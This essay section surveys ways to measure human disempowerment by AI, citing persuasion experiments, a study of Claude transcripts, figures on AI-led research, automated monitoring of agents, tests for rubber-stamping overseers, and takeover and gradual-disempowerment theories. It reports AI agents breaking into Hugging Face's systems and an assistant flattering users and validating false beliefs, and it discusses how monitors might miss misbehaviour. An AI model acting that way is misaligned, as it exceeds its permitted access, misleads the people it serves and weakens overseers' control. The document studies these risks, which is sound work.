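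The estimate could easily be wrong. People who choose to use an assistant may differ from those who don't, so it would be better to decide at random which towns get it first. Influence also spreads through conversation. If residents of the second town heard the same arguments from friends and support there fell by another 10 points, the estimate would shrink from 26 points to 16, even though the assistant's real influence had grown.

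The assistant might have produced an effect of 26 points just by telling residents something true about parking, which would not show that it could choose what people want. To test this, researchers could randomly assign residents to a version that argues for the car park or one that argues for the park, as some persuasion experiments do. If 70 percent of the first group and 45 percent of the second ended up wanting the car park, whoever instructs the assistant can move support by 25 points. If about 65 percent of both groups wanted it, the instructions would have made little difference, and something common to the conversations, such as the facts, would better explain the effect.

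Switching the assistant off is a less reliable test. People often keep a view after forgetting where it came from, so if nobody went back to wanting the park, that would not show they had reached their new view independently.

These comparisons become harder as more people use AI systems. Once everyone does, there is no unexposed group, and people who have used such systems since childhood have no earlier preferences to compare. Researchers can randomise which version people get at any time, but to find out what people wanted before the systems spread, they need surveys from that period.

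## What has been measured about real AI systems so far?

The best evidence that AI systems can change what people want comes from randomised experiments. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had 6,923 people chat by text with an AI system or a human persuader, without telling them which. In the first three of the four studies, participants rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI system about a non-political topic. A persuader's effect is the difference in agreement between the people it talked to and the control group, as in Dahl's measure of power-over.

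The human persuaders included professional canvassers, the top performers in a four-round persuasion tournament, and 56 debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. The debaters had three weeks' notice, paid time for research and a chance to win £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | Lead of the AI systems (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen laypeople | 4.7 | 8.2 |
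| Top tournament performers | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

Coaching the debaters with the AI system that had beaten them helped little, if at all. But the AI systems lost their lead over the coached debaters when the researchers made the systems write about as briefly and slowly as the debaters. The systems made about 12 checkable claims per conversation under this limit and about 37 without it. Persuaders who made more claims were more persuasive, whether or not the claims were accurate, and participants mostly could not tell which claims were false. So the advantage seems to come mostly from how much information an AI system can produce in a few minutes.

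The fourth study measured behavior. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to either an AI system or a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. The AI system raised the average gift by about 21 pence, and the canvassers raised it by about 7 pence. The money was real, but it is easier to give away a pound you have just received than to set up a monthly donation.

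Most of the effect on attitudes did not last. When the researchers followed up with participants five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. In the donation study, neither effect was detectable after four and a half months.

The scope of this power depends on how many people have such conversations. If a campaign persuaded one voter in a hundred to have one, the average shift across the electorate would be about 0.13 points on the day and 0.02 points months later. The effects of repeated conversations might add up, but the experiments didn't test this. Hackenburg and colleagues also point out that a system may be unable to contact the people it is supposed to persuade, and that few people outside a paid study will discuss policy with a stranger for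 14 minutes.

How much the AI adds also depends on the baseline. If the campaign would otherwise have hired canvassers to have the same conversations, switching to AI adds only about 6 points to the immediate effect, rather than 13.

The researchers chose which positions the AI systems argued for, so the researchers held the power in these experiments. Outside the laboratory, it might go to those who can afford the best systems, or to the developers, who can decide which positions their models will argue for. Cheap persuasion could also help a small charity compete with a rich one. The experiments don't show what an AI system would do with its ability to persuade if it had aims of its own.

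### Disempowerment in chat transcripts

In ordinary use, nobody has told the AI system to change the user's mind. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of disempowerment in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic.

They call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that the person's beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments are not authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. Their example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI assistant might wrongly convince her that the forest is degraded scrubland, pressure her into putting the economy first when she cares more about the forest, or draft a public comment for her that doesn't express her view.

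This definition concerns what happens to people within their circumstances, not how many options they have. A prisoner who understands his situation and acts on his values is empowered in this sense, although he would score low on Heitzig and Potham's measure. Someone with plenty of money and freedom may be disempowered because an assistant has convinced him that his neighbours are spying on him.

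People's values are seldom clear from a transcript, so Sharma and colleagues mainly measured the potential for disempowerment. One Claude model screened out conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones. A more capable one rated the potential for each of the three kinds of distortion in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. Confirming a user's delusion about a government plot would count as severe potential for distorting reality. Other software grouped and summarised the conversations so that the researchers could look for patterns without reading private chats.

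Severe potential for distorting users' beliefs about reality appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. Severe potential for distorting their value judgments or actions was rarer, though each appeared in more than 1 in 10,000 conversations. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1 percent of those about software development. The assistant rarely invented falsehoods. It more often flattered users by agreeing with what they already believed, or wrote complete messages for them to send to a partner or relative.

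The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had actually happened, such as regret or action based on a false belief. They found distorted beliefs in 0.048 percent of conversations (roughly 720 in the sample) and distorted actions in 0.018 percent (roughly 270). Some users who had sent messages drafted by Claude later complained to it that "it wasn't me". The true rates are probably higher, because many people who regret following an assistant's advice will never tell the assistant.

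Small classification errors can greatly distort rates this low. Over 95 percent of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but a classifier that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every rating except "severe". If the model wrongly rated 1 in 2,000 conversations as severe, those mistakes would make up about two thirds of the 0.076 percent. The screening step erred in the other direction, dropping a little over a tenth of the conversations it should have kept.

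Even perfect ratings of single chats could not show an effect on society. The researchers could not follow people from one conversation to the next, so they could not tell whether a hundred worrying chats came from a hundred people or from one. They also had no comparison group of similar people who didn't use an assistant. Some effects can't be seen in any single transcript. If an assistant gave a thousand residents accurate answers about the forest that all mentioned the new jobs first, every conversation could be rated "none", even though the answers together might decide a public consultation. But a thousand regrettable messages to former partners could cause a lot of misery without changing who governs.

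Sharma and colleagues distinguish their subject from gradual disempowerment, a scenario in which AI displaces people from the economy and culture until they can no longer steer either. They suggest that the two could be connected, because teams of people and AI assistants might outcompete people working alone, even if the teams' work no longer expressed their members' values. This is plausible, but the transcripts contain no information about whether such teams outcompete people working alone.

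### The research that Claude leads

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 percent in February. The company plans to publish such figures regularly, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026). The figure is relevant to how the power of AI might grow, because a system that did all the research needed to build its own successor could become much more capable with little human involvement.

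As Raj explains in *AI is now building AI*, the measure uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI. The scale runs from AL0, where AI has no part in a task, to AL5, where AI works with no human involvement. At AL3, AI "collaborates", doing large parts of the task under close direction. At AL4, it "leads", completing most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises. In August, more than 90 percent of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

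According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic based the measure on internal records, including Slack messages. It used its own models to do the rating, which makes the figure hard to check. If the models gave AI too much credit, or if employees began to document AI's contributions more carefully, the share would rise without any change in who did the work. Outsiders could test this by rating a random sample of the same tasks. The share may also depend on how the work is divided into tasks, just as a count of areas depends on how the economy is divided.

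The 26 percent measures how people and AI divide the work, but not who chose the projects or whether the supervisors could do them without Claude. Claude can "lead" a project without being in charge of it. A builder who renovates a kitchen from a one-page brief would also be at AL4, and the owner can still change the plan or dismiss him.

In a later study, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, worked with Anthropic from August to October 2026 to estimate how much difference AI had made. According to Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos*, METR concluded that the company's models were improving about 1.9 times as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, though this estimate was very uncertain. Anthropic's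 researchers still used the models mainly as assistants.

METR warned that its index covers tasks that are easy to check and might exaggerate the improvement. Before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so outsiders have to rely on METR's judgment more than usual. Even if the estimate is right, it concerns the speed of research, not control over its direction.

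### Why adoption does not show disempowerment

The most common figures about AI measure how much people use it. Rai reports in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* that Claude wrote more than 90 percent of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September 2026. Anthropic has also reported that users of Claude Code, its programming agent, spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* objects that such figures don't distinguish empowering uses of AI from disempowering ones. An AI could write most of a company's code and still have little power over what the company builds.

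More detailed usage figures don't settle the matter either. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that in March 2026 AI agents at Anthropic worked more hours than its human employees for the first time. Yet the agents spend around 80 percent of their session time waiting for human input. This shows that people are still involved, but not that they decide anything, since an employee can end the wait by approving a request without reading it.

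Rai reports that the daily volume of code per engineer was more than 45 times the 2024 average. An engineer who spent an hour a day reading colleagues' code in 2024 would need more than 45 hours a day to read the same proportion at the same speed. Unless many more people are reading the code, they must be reading a much smaller fraction of it or reading it far less carefully. Claude reviews code as well as writing it. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* had already described human review as the constraint on the company's work.

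Software also does most of the supervision of Anthropic's agents. In August, about 30,000 of them were at work at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform. An automated monitor checks every action before an agent carries it out. That month it blocked over 20,000 of more than a billion decisions, or about 1 in 47,000. A second system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, of which about 50 reach a person. This may be a sensible use of people's time if the software picks the right 50, but if it doesn't, they may have no way of knowing.

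For Anthropic's *Economic Index*, Claude answered questions about anonymised transcripts, including how much autonomy each user had given it (Anthropic, 2026). This is an improvement on counting use, although Claude is again rating its own conversations. It would be even more useful to know whether users could take the autonomy back. Someone who lets an assistant manage her calendar may be able to take over again tomorrow, while a company that has dismissed its accountants might need a year.

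The LessWrong post suggests adding interviews. In November 2026 Anthropic published *Working with AI*, based on interviews with 58 of its customers. According to HeadTopics' Japanese summary, only two reported that employees had lost their jobs to automation, but five had dismissed people who refused to adopt AI. A usage figure would count an employee who loves the tool the same as one who uses it for fear of losing his job. A law firm reported that its junior lawyers had fewer chances to learn drafting because AI now wrote some first drafts, so the firm had them correct those drafts with senior colleagues. Customers of one AI company are not a representative sample, but interviews like these can show whether people could refuse to use AI and what they might soon be unable to do without it.

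### Testing the people in charge

Anthropic's figure of 1 block in 47,000 decisions could mean that the agents rarely do anything wrong, or that the monitor rarely notices. Testers can tell which by planting bad decisions, as in the rubber-stamping tests for human overseers.

Such a test needs good decisions as well as bad ones. Suppose two overseers each reject 30 of 100 planted bad decisions. The first also rejects 30 of 100 good ones, so his rejections are unrelated to quality. The second rejects only one of 100 good ones, so she is clearly exercising some judgment, though she still misses most of the bad decisions. Subtracting the rejection rate for good decisions from the rate for bad ones, following Dahl, gives 0 for the first overseer and 0.29 for the second.

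The number of planted cases also matters, because an overseer who catches 6 out of 20 might have a true catch rate from about 15 to 52 percent. The overseers also must not be able to recognise the planted cases, or they will be careful only with those.

A good result still wouldn't prove that the overseers have power. The testers would have to track what happened after each rejection. An agent might reword the proposal until someone accepted it, or a manager might overrule the overseer to meet a deadline. A reply to the LessWrong post adds that people might identify a failure correctly but respond too slowly. If a trading system completes its orders in one second and the overseer needs a minute to object, she couldn't stop them even if her judgment were perfect.

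Asking people whether they feel disempowered is much cheaper, and it may be the only way to learn some things, such as whether an employee feels able to refuse. But it is likely to fail when an AI system has distorted people's beliefs. Sharma and colleagues found that most users who adopted and acted on false beliefs that Claude had validated continued to hold them. Users also gave a thumbs-up more often to conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential than to conversations in general.

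People also aren't very good at judging AI's effect on their own work. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* refers to earlier METR research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to surveys about this. In informal polls in October 2026, some Anthropic employees thought the latest model made them up to 12 times faster, while METR estimated that the company's progress had sped up by a factor of 1.9. It would be a mistake to infer either figure from the other, because they measure different things: a programmer can write code much faster and still have to wait for an experiment to finish.

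The third proposal is to test how well people can predict what a system will do. Here too the raw score can mislead. If a bank's system approves 90 percent of loan applications, anyone who always guesses "approved" will be right 90 percent of the time. Being able to predict a system also doesn't mean being able to control it, just as a commuter may know the train timetable by heart but have no way to change it. Some control is possible even without prediction, since a client can send back her architect's drawings without having known what they would look like. A better test might be to ask people how the system's decisions would change if they gave it a different instruction, and then give the instruction to see if they were right. Someone who does well on this test knows how to get what she wants from the system, at least while it continues to follow instructions.

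### Seven hundred agents and one break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. An investigation that METR published in August found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. The event was very large by number of agents but small by number of organisations, since it involved only OpenAI and Hugging Face.

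Neither number measures what the agents had gained by the end of the attack. Measuring that would require listing the money, data, computing capacity and access they still held at various dates, and whether anyone could take these away. The agents did not gain lasting control over OpenAI, which still had the power to stop them. According to the company's August technical report, the attack took place from 11 to 13 July. OpenAI found that the agents were probably responsible on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, and then moved to contain them. It also paused some training, as Ghaffary notes in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*.

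The order could easily be reversed. For example, a single agent could hold the only working passwords to a country's tax system for three years. A count would record one agent and one organisation, with far fewer agents than in the July incident. But the government would have lost the ability to collect its own taxes, and it could not fix this by pausing a training run.

The 700 agents belonged to one company and coordinated their work, so they are better treated as a single unit, like the ten copies monitoring the power station.

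### An index without scores

In *The AI Power Disparity Index*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2025) propose a way to combine several dimensions of power. They begin with four groups: universities and researchers, civil society, the technology sector and government. For each pair, the index would describe one group's power over the other using Dahl's four dimensions (base, means, responses and probabilities) and Harsanyi's two costs. For example, technology companies can use their money (base) to fund research (means) and so affect which topics universities study (response).

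Four groups have 12 such one-way relationships, so six entries for each would make 72, even if every group could obtain only one response from every other. Kim and colleagues have published a framework for an index, with illustrations, but have not scored any of these entries. They also have not fixed a formula for combining the dimensions, which they recognise may not be comparable. They recommend settling the details by the Delphi method, in which experts answer questions anonymously, read a summary of everyone's answers and answer again until the answers stabilise. Anonymity is particularly useful here because some of the experts would have power over others. For instance, a campaigner might hesitate to contradict a company that funds her organisation.

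The framework covers only power-over that someone exercises, not power that an agent holds but doesn't use. The groups are also very broad. Civil society includes both well-funded organisations and the general public, so its score might rise because a few organisations won lawsuits, even if most people had less say than before. All four groups consist of people and their institutions, so an AI system that took over decisions inside a ministry would not appear as a separate holder of power, and its influence might count as the government's.

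Kim and colleagues already suggest that the technology sector is gaining power over the other groups. They infer this from changes in the sector's resources, namely cheaper hardware, growing private investment and the wide availability of capable models. They may well be right, but confirming it would require knowing what the other groups now do differently, and such information is scarce. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) warns that the data infrastructure for tracking AI's impact is struggling to keep pace with the technology.

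## Which measures register the different forms of human disempowerment?

A person with a good job, a comfortable home and close friends may still have no say in how her country is run. *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (Bales, 2024) distinguishes three forms of disempowerment that could follow if AI systems seized power. Domination means the systems have illegitimate power over people. Incapacitation means people lose the ability to build good lives from day to day, for example because they can't get food, shelter or company. Disenfranchisement means humanity loses its influence over the decisions that shape civilisation.

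Power over someone isn't always domination. Bales borrows the example of a basketball coach who decides how the players train and which positions they play, but with their consent and for their good. He mostly leaves open what makes power illegitimate, though one plausible sign is that its holder could use it against the interests of the people subject to it. Bales also separates potential domination, where someone holds such power but may not use it, from active domination, where they do use it.

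Disenfranchisement concerns humanity as a species. If one human ruled the world, nearly everyone else would lose their say, but Bales would not call this disenfranchisement, because a human would still be making the decisions.

### When an AI system's gain is not people's loss

AI systems could gain power without anyone losing it. Bales shows that the argument that someone must lose, probably including people, uses "power" in two senses. Power-over implies a loser when it is illegitimate, since nobody can dominate without dominating somebody. Power-to doesn't imply a loser, since a researcher who cures cancer may become rich and able to do much more than before, while her patients will also be able to do more. AI systems are usually expected to seek power because money, computing capacity and other resources help with almost any goal. This is a reason to expect them to seek power-to, which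 they could gain without people losing power.

The argument needs a further premise about what AI systems would do to people. In *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, Dung proposes that disempowering humanity is useful for a large range of misaligned goals, so a system with such goals will try to do it. This completes the argument only if the premise is true, and Bales asks under what conditions it would be.

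An AI system might want power over people to use their labour, or to stop them from switching it off or building a rival. But this motive exists only within a range of capability that Bales calls a Goldilocks zone. A weak system could not overpower people, and an extremely capable one might not need their labour or be threatened by them. If capabilities grow smoothly, systems may pass through this zone, but the zone may not exist.

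Even inside the zone, force would have to work better than trade. Countries often benefit from one another's labour by buying goods, which is cheaper and safer than invasion. An AI system that attacked people would risk retaliation from them and from any AI systems they still controlled. Economic pressure can also dominate people, but someone who expects this has to explain how the trade would disempower those people.

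Even if an AI system does not aim to control people, they could also lose out because of how it acquires or uses power-to, for example by taking land or energy they need. This does not require a Goldilocks zone, but it does require the system to have very ambitious goals. In Bales's example, a trading system that tries to make as much money as possible, without any limit on time or method, has a reason to take everything it can get, while one that advises on a single share purchase within the next minute does not.

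Bales concludes that radical disempowerment is fairly likely if AI systems become far more capable than people and pursue goals of unlimited scope. However, he considers the existing arguments for these assumptions speculative. His analysis is another reason to measure people's losses separately from AI systems' gains.

### Losing influence without a takeover

Bales limits his analysis to AI systems that actively seize power. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could lose their influence even if no system tried to take it. They think economies, cultures and governments serve people reasonably well partly because these institutions need people to function. In the United States, about 60 percent of national output goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent. Companies pay people because they need workers, and they make what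 people want because workers spend their wages.

People also steer these institutions deliberately, by voting, striking or boycotting a company. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to weaken this kind of control too, because a strike has little force if AI systems can do the strikers' jobs. But they think the institutions' less visible dependence on human work matters more. Governments that live on oil revenue instead of taxes tend to be less responsive to their citizens, and a government that lived on taxes from AI companies might behave similarly. Such a government might also stop needing police officers and soldiers, who can refuse an order to fire on a crowd.

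A healthy institution might fail to correct a failing one. Suppose AI systems do most of the work, and the government taxes the profits and pays everyone a generous income. People can still buy what they need, but they now depend on the government for their income, while the government no longer depends on them for taxes. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden. The companies that profit from automation would also have money to lobby against the tax.

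Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that scenarios of this kind show a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, and that they include feedback that worsens the problem but none that slows it. He points out that people have often shaped how societies adopt a technology, and he expects conflict over AI to redirect its development, sometimes abruptly.

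This is a fair criticism of the scenario as a forecast. Kulveit and colleagues do consider opposition, but they expect companies and countries that hand work to AI to outcompete those that refuse. There is a little small-scale evidence for this, since a few of Anthropic's customers had dismissed people who refused to adopt AI. But dismissing one reluctant employee is much easier than defeating a popular movement or a law. Jedlička doesn't show that opposition would succeed, either.

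Kulveit and colleagues propose several ways to detect gradual human disempowerment, including AI's share of national output (counted separately from labour and capital), the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems, and the amount AI systems spend without supervision. They also suggest the complexity of legislation as a rough guide to whether people can understand their laws. That seems a weak indicator, because people have written incomprehensible tax codes without AI, and AI could also make a complex law easier to understand.

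### When people cannot regain what they lost

A company that lets an AI system choose its suppliers gives up some influence, but it can end the arrangement if it still has staff who could do the job. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) defines permanent disempowerment as humanity losing both meaningful influence over civilisation's long-term course and every realistic means of restoring that influence. Delegation alone causes neither loss if people keep the right to decide, a usable replacement and institutions that can change the arrangement. Humanity could be permanently disempowered even if it were materially prosperous.

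Stead and Hobbs include a similar condition in their definition of extreme AI-driven power concentration. AI has to enable one actor or a small group to severely disempower a majority of people, and the resulting order has to reinforce itself so that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. Because those who gain power could all be human, the definition covers a human world ruler, whom Bales's concept of disenfranchisement excludes.

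Stead and Hobbs call this condition structural entrenchment. They explain it by asking why past concentrations of power ended. Rulers depended on generals and officials who could turn against them, workers could withdraw their labour, rival countries could catch up, and dictators eventually died. AI might weaken each of these limits. A ruler could rely on loyal AI systems instead of officials, whoever led in AI could use it to extend their lead, and an AI system could keep enforcing a ruler's values after the ruler died. A society might also become unable to function without the systems that control it.

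Measuring entrenchment would require estimating people's chances of getting their power back. Suppose that over the next decade an election has a 30 percent chance of removing a ruler, a general strike has a 20 percent chance and a revolt by officials has a 10 percent chance. If these chances are independent, the probability that the ruler is removed is 1 − 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9, or about 50 percent. If AI halves all three chances, the probability drops to about 27 percent, even though all three routes are still open.

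Independence is a generous assumption, since the system that breaks the strike may also be able to identify disloyal officials. If the strike and the revolt could succeed only when the election would have removed the ruler anyway, the original probability would be 30 percent, not 50. Nobody can estimate these probabilities precisely, but even rough estimates would be more informative about permanence than the number of decisions AI systems make today.

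### Decisive strategic advantage

An agent's power could become global once it crosses a threshold, instead of increasing smoothly. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom introduced the term "decisive strategic advantage" for an advantage large enough for its holder to set up a permanent world government with a single decision-maker. The post *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* proposes a test that is easier to apply. An actor has such an advantage if it is able, and plausibly willing, to stop everyone else from developing stronger technology than its own while it continues to advance.

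The post compares this with the late 1940s, when only the United States had practical atomic weapons. Some senior officers wanted to attack the Soviet Union before it could build its own, but the idea went no further than a strategy exercise. Whether the United States could have won such a war is debatable, but it lacked the political will, so it would fail the test.

Including an actor's willingness to act makes sense for predicting what it will do. It is less helpful for measuring power, because a country could then gain a decisive advantage overnight by changing presidents, without any new weapons. It would be better to report ability and willingness separately.

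The threshold can be very sharp. Suppose a rival has 100 nuclear missiles, and a surprise attack would destroy each one with a probability of 99 percent. If the missiles survive or fail independently, the probability that at least one survives is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63 percent. If the attacker raises the 99 percent to 99.99, that probability falls to 1 percent. This improvement of less than one percentage point per missile could decide whether the attacker can ignore the threat of retaliation, yet it would barely change an index of military strength.

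Critics doubt that better AI would let anyone cross this threshold. New weapons take experiments, materials and energy as well as intelligence, and they may not work the first time in battle. Secrets leak, and if AI improves over months or years instead of hours, several projects may advance together, with none far ahead. Rivals who feared a decisive advantage would also have reason to sabotage a leading project before it succeeded.

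Agents can gain global power without crossing the threshold. In the gradual scenario, humans end up disempowered even though no single actor could stop the others. Someone watching only for a decisive advantage could therefore miss this disempowerment.

### A smaller share of a larger economy

Some measures of disempowerment are purely relative. *Artificial General Intelligence and the End of Human Employment* (2025) defines human economic power as people's fraction of all labour income, where the total includes what AI systems earn from their work. If people earn $60 trillion in wages and AI systems earn nothing, the fraction is 100 percent. If people later earn $90 trillion and AI systems earn $910 trillion, the fraction falls to 9 percent even though people's wages have risen by half. In the paper's own model, wages fall as AI does more work, but the definition doesn't require this. The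 fraction also omits any income that people receive from owning the AI systems.

People can be better off even as their share of resources falls, so someone could reasonably ask why a falling share should count as disempowerment. Kulveit and colleagues accept that people could stay wealthy or become wealthier while losing influence compared with AI systems, and they call this relative disempowerment. They distinguish it from absolute disempowerment, in which people struggle to meet even basic needs.

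A relative loss can become an absolute one when something is in fixed supply. Suppose people control 90 of an economy's output of 100. Output then grows to 1,000 and people control 200, so they can afford more than twice as many manufactured goods at the old prices. But if people and AI systems both spend a tenth of their income on land, and the amount of land is fixed, people's share of it falls from 90 percent to 20 percent. They end up with less than a quarter of the land they had before.

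The harm from this depends on how much people need the scarce resource. If AI systems' demand for data centre land raised land prices, food would become more expensive too. If people owned their land and refused to sell it, having a small share of output would harm them much less.

Rising income may also be a poor guide to what happens next. Kulveit and colleagues show a simplified trajectory in which wages rise as AI takes over more tasks, then collapse shortly before it can do them all. This is an illustration, not a forecast, but if wages did follow this path, anyone tracking them would have almost no warning of the collapse.

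A different reply is that comfort doesn't give people a say. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, describes a future America where voters elect whoever offers them the best material benefits. They go along with this because they are getting rich, while a handful of people decide foreign policy, investment and what information the public receives. According to the interviewer, Qureshi, Hadshar thinks such gradual changes could be just as dangerous as a coup. Kulveit and colleagues compare people's possible future with the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, who in some ways have a more vibrant culture than ever but have little influence over the states they live in.

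This reply seems right about disenfranchisement but not about incapacitation. Someone who becomes richer, healthier and freer in her daily life has gained the capacity to build a good life, even if AI systems have gained much more. Whether she has also lost her say depends on who makes the large decisions, which her income doesn't show.

Bales considers an extreme case in which people keep most of Earth's resources while AI systems take the rest of the Milky Way and build a civilisation there. People would have a tiny share of the galaxy but could still flourish on Earth. Bales counts this as a form of disenfranchisement, since people would have no say in most of what civilisation did. He admits that some would not call it disempowerment, and thinks the answer depends partly on how undesirable the outcome is. The answer also depends on the baseline, because people would lose nearly all their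 influence if they would otherwise have settled the galaxy, but none if they would never have left Earth.

### Three AI systems in an invented world

A small model shows how much the measures can differ. Suppose a world has four areas (energy, finance, health care and public information), each with an outcome of 1 or 0. People want 1 in every area and would get it without AI. An AI system's goal is 0 in every area. There are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 combinations of outcomes, so people who can choose freely have log₂ 16 = 4 bits of options.

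Consider three different AI systems, each in its own copy of this world.

- The specialist owns 40 percent of all resources. It fixes health care at 0 and can't affect the other areas.
- The chokepoint holder owns 2 percent of all resources. It runs energy and keeps it at 0. The other three areas depend on its supply, so it can also force them to 0 by threatening to cut them off.
- The adviser owns nothing. It recommends 0 in every area, and people come to want 0, and choose it, 90 percent of the time.

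| | Specialist | Chokepoint holder | Adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of resources (percent) | 40 | 2 | 0 |
| Areas directly affected | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Expected number of areas changed | 1 | 4 (1 if it does not use the chokepoint) | 3.6 |
| Options left to people (bits) | 3 | 0 (3 if it does not use the chokepoint) | 4 on paper |

The specialist has by far the largest share of resources, but it changes only one area. People can still choose freely in the other three, which leaves them 8 combinations, or 3 bits. The specialist's resources would matter more if it could spend them to gain influence in the other areas, but the model doesn't allow that.

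In Bales's terms, the specialist need not dominate anyone, since it can run the hospitals without giving people orders. Whether it incapacitates them depends on what outcome 0 is. Many people lose the capacity for a decent life if 0 means nobody can get treatment, but hardly anyone does if it means hospitals keep their records in an inconvenient format. The options measure gives 3 bits in both cases. People have also lost their say over one area of civilisation, but this falls far short of general disenfranchisement.

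The chokepoint holder directly affects only energy, so a count of areas ranks it equal with the specialist. But its threat brings the other three areas to 0, which leaves only one possible combination, or 0 bits (log₂ 1 = 0). This is active domination, because people do what they otherwise wouldn't, and complete disenfranchisement, because they no longer influence any outcome. It could also be incapacitation, depending on what the outcomes are.

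If the chokepoint holder makes no threat, people keep 3 bits and the system has changed one area. Its results in the last two rows match the specialist's, and its share of resources is much smaller, but people are in a far weaker position because they keep the other three areas only as long as the system leaves them alone. This is potential domination, and detecting it requires calculating what the system could do as well as what it does.

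*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) defines a person's power as the best result she can guarantee whatever the AI system does. By this definition, people can guarantee outcome 1 in three areas in the world with the specialist, but in none in the world with the chokepoint holder, even if the system never makes a threat.

A worst-case measure cannot distinguish trustworthy agents from untrustworthy ones. A patient under anaesthetic cannot guarantee any outcome that her surgeon might act to prevent, but few people would call her disempowered. Bales's requirement that domination be illegitimate addresses this difference, but applying it requires a judgment about consent, interests and accountability that counting outcomes cannot provide.

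### The adviser and people's goals

The adviser has no resources and never forces anyone to do anything. Yet it changes 4 × 0.9, or 3.6, areas on average, because people would otherwise have chosen 1 in all of them. The average does not show one difference from the chokepoint holder. If people decide about each area independently, the probability that all four end up at 0 is 0.9⁴, or about 66 percent, so there is about a 34 percent chance that at least one stays at 1.

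People nominally have 4 bits because they could still obtain any of the 16 combinations if they wanted it, but the adviser has changed what they want. Suppose instead that they still want 1 but habitually follow the adviser's recommendations, so their own choice takes effect only 10 percent of the time. In each area, they are then certain to attain outcome 0 if that is their goal, but have only a 10 percent chance of attaining outcome 1. Heitzig and Potham's formula for one person's power, with their suggested exponent of 2, gives log₂(1² + 0.1²), or 0.014 bits, for each area and about 0.06 bits for all four.

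The outcomes are the same in both versions, but the score is 4 bits in one and almost 0 in the other, depending entirely on whether the modeller treats following advice as a change of goals or as a failure to act on them. This may be very hard to determine for real people. A man who takes his assistant's advice on every investment may not know whether the advice has changed his mind or he has just stopped thinking about his investments.

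Oberman models only the version in which goals stay the same, leaving changes in what people want to future work. In the model's simplest example, a person repeatedly chooses between a hard task that she values and an easy one that she doesn't, while the adviser recommends the easy one. If she follows the advice in a fraction ε of the rounds, she can guarantee the valued task in only 1 − ε of them. With ε at 90 percent, this is 0.1 for each area, or a total of 0.4 across the four areas in the invented world.

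Of Bales's forms, the adviser comes closest to disenfranchisement, since it largely determines what happens in every area, but it doesn't fit neatly. Bales says in a note that an AI system that influenced civilisation by shaping people's beliefs and preferences would not strictly disenfranchise them, though it would raise similar issues.

It is also uncertain whether people in this case have lost anything, and the table would be the same either way. Sharma and colleagues stress that deferring to an AI system is disempowering only if it distorts people's beliefs, value judgments or actions. People may simply have learned that outcome 0 is better, if the adviser gave accurate reasons that they would endorse on reflection. But if it lied or wore them down, they have lost control of all four areas.

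### Time and resistance

The model describes a single moment, and adding time can change the order of the three systems. Suppose the chokepoint holder uses its power at once, but people build another energy supply within two years and take back all four areas. Over a decade, they lose 4 × 2 = 8 area-years. They lose 10 if the specialist keeps health care for the whole decade, and 36 to the adviser if its influence stays constant.

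That influence would probably not be constant. Oberman's model makes reliance grow with use and fade with disuse:

ε next time = (1 − δ)ε + η(1 − ε),

where η is how strongly the adviser's messages build reliance and δ is how quickly it fades. Suppose η is 5 percent a week and nothing fades. Starting from zero, people would follow the advice 90 percent of the time after about 45 weeks. If reliance also faded by 5 percent a week, it would level off at 50 percent, and the adviser would change only two areas on average. Oberman calls the equation a deliberate caricature, and these rates are invented. But they show that a measurement in the first month would reveal little about where the relationship was heading.

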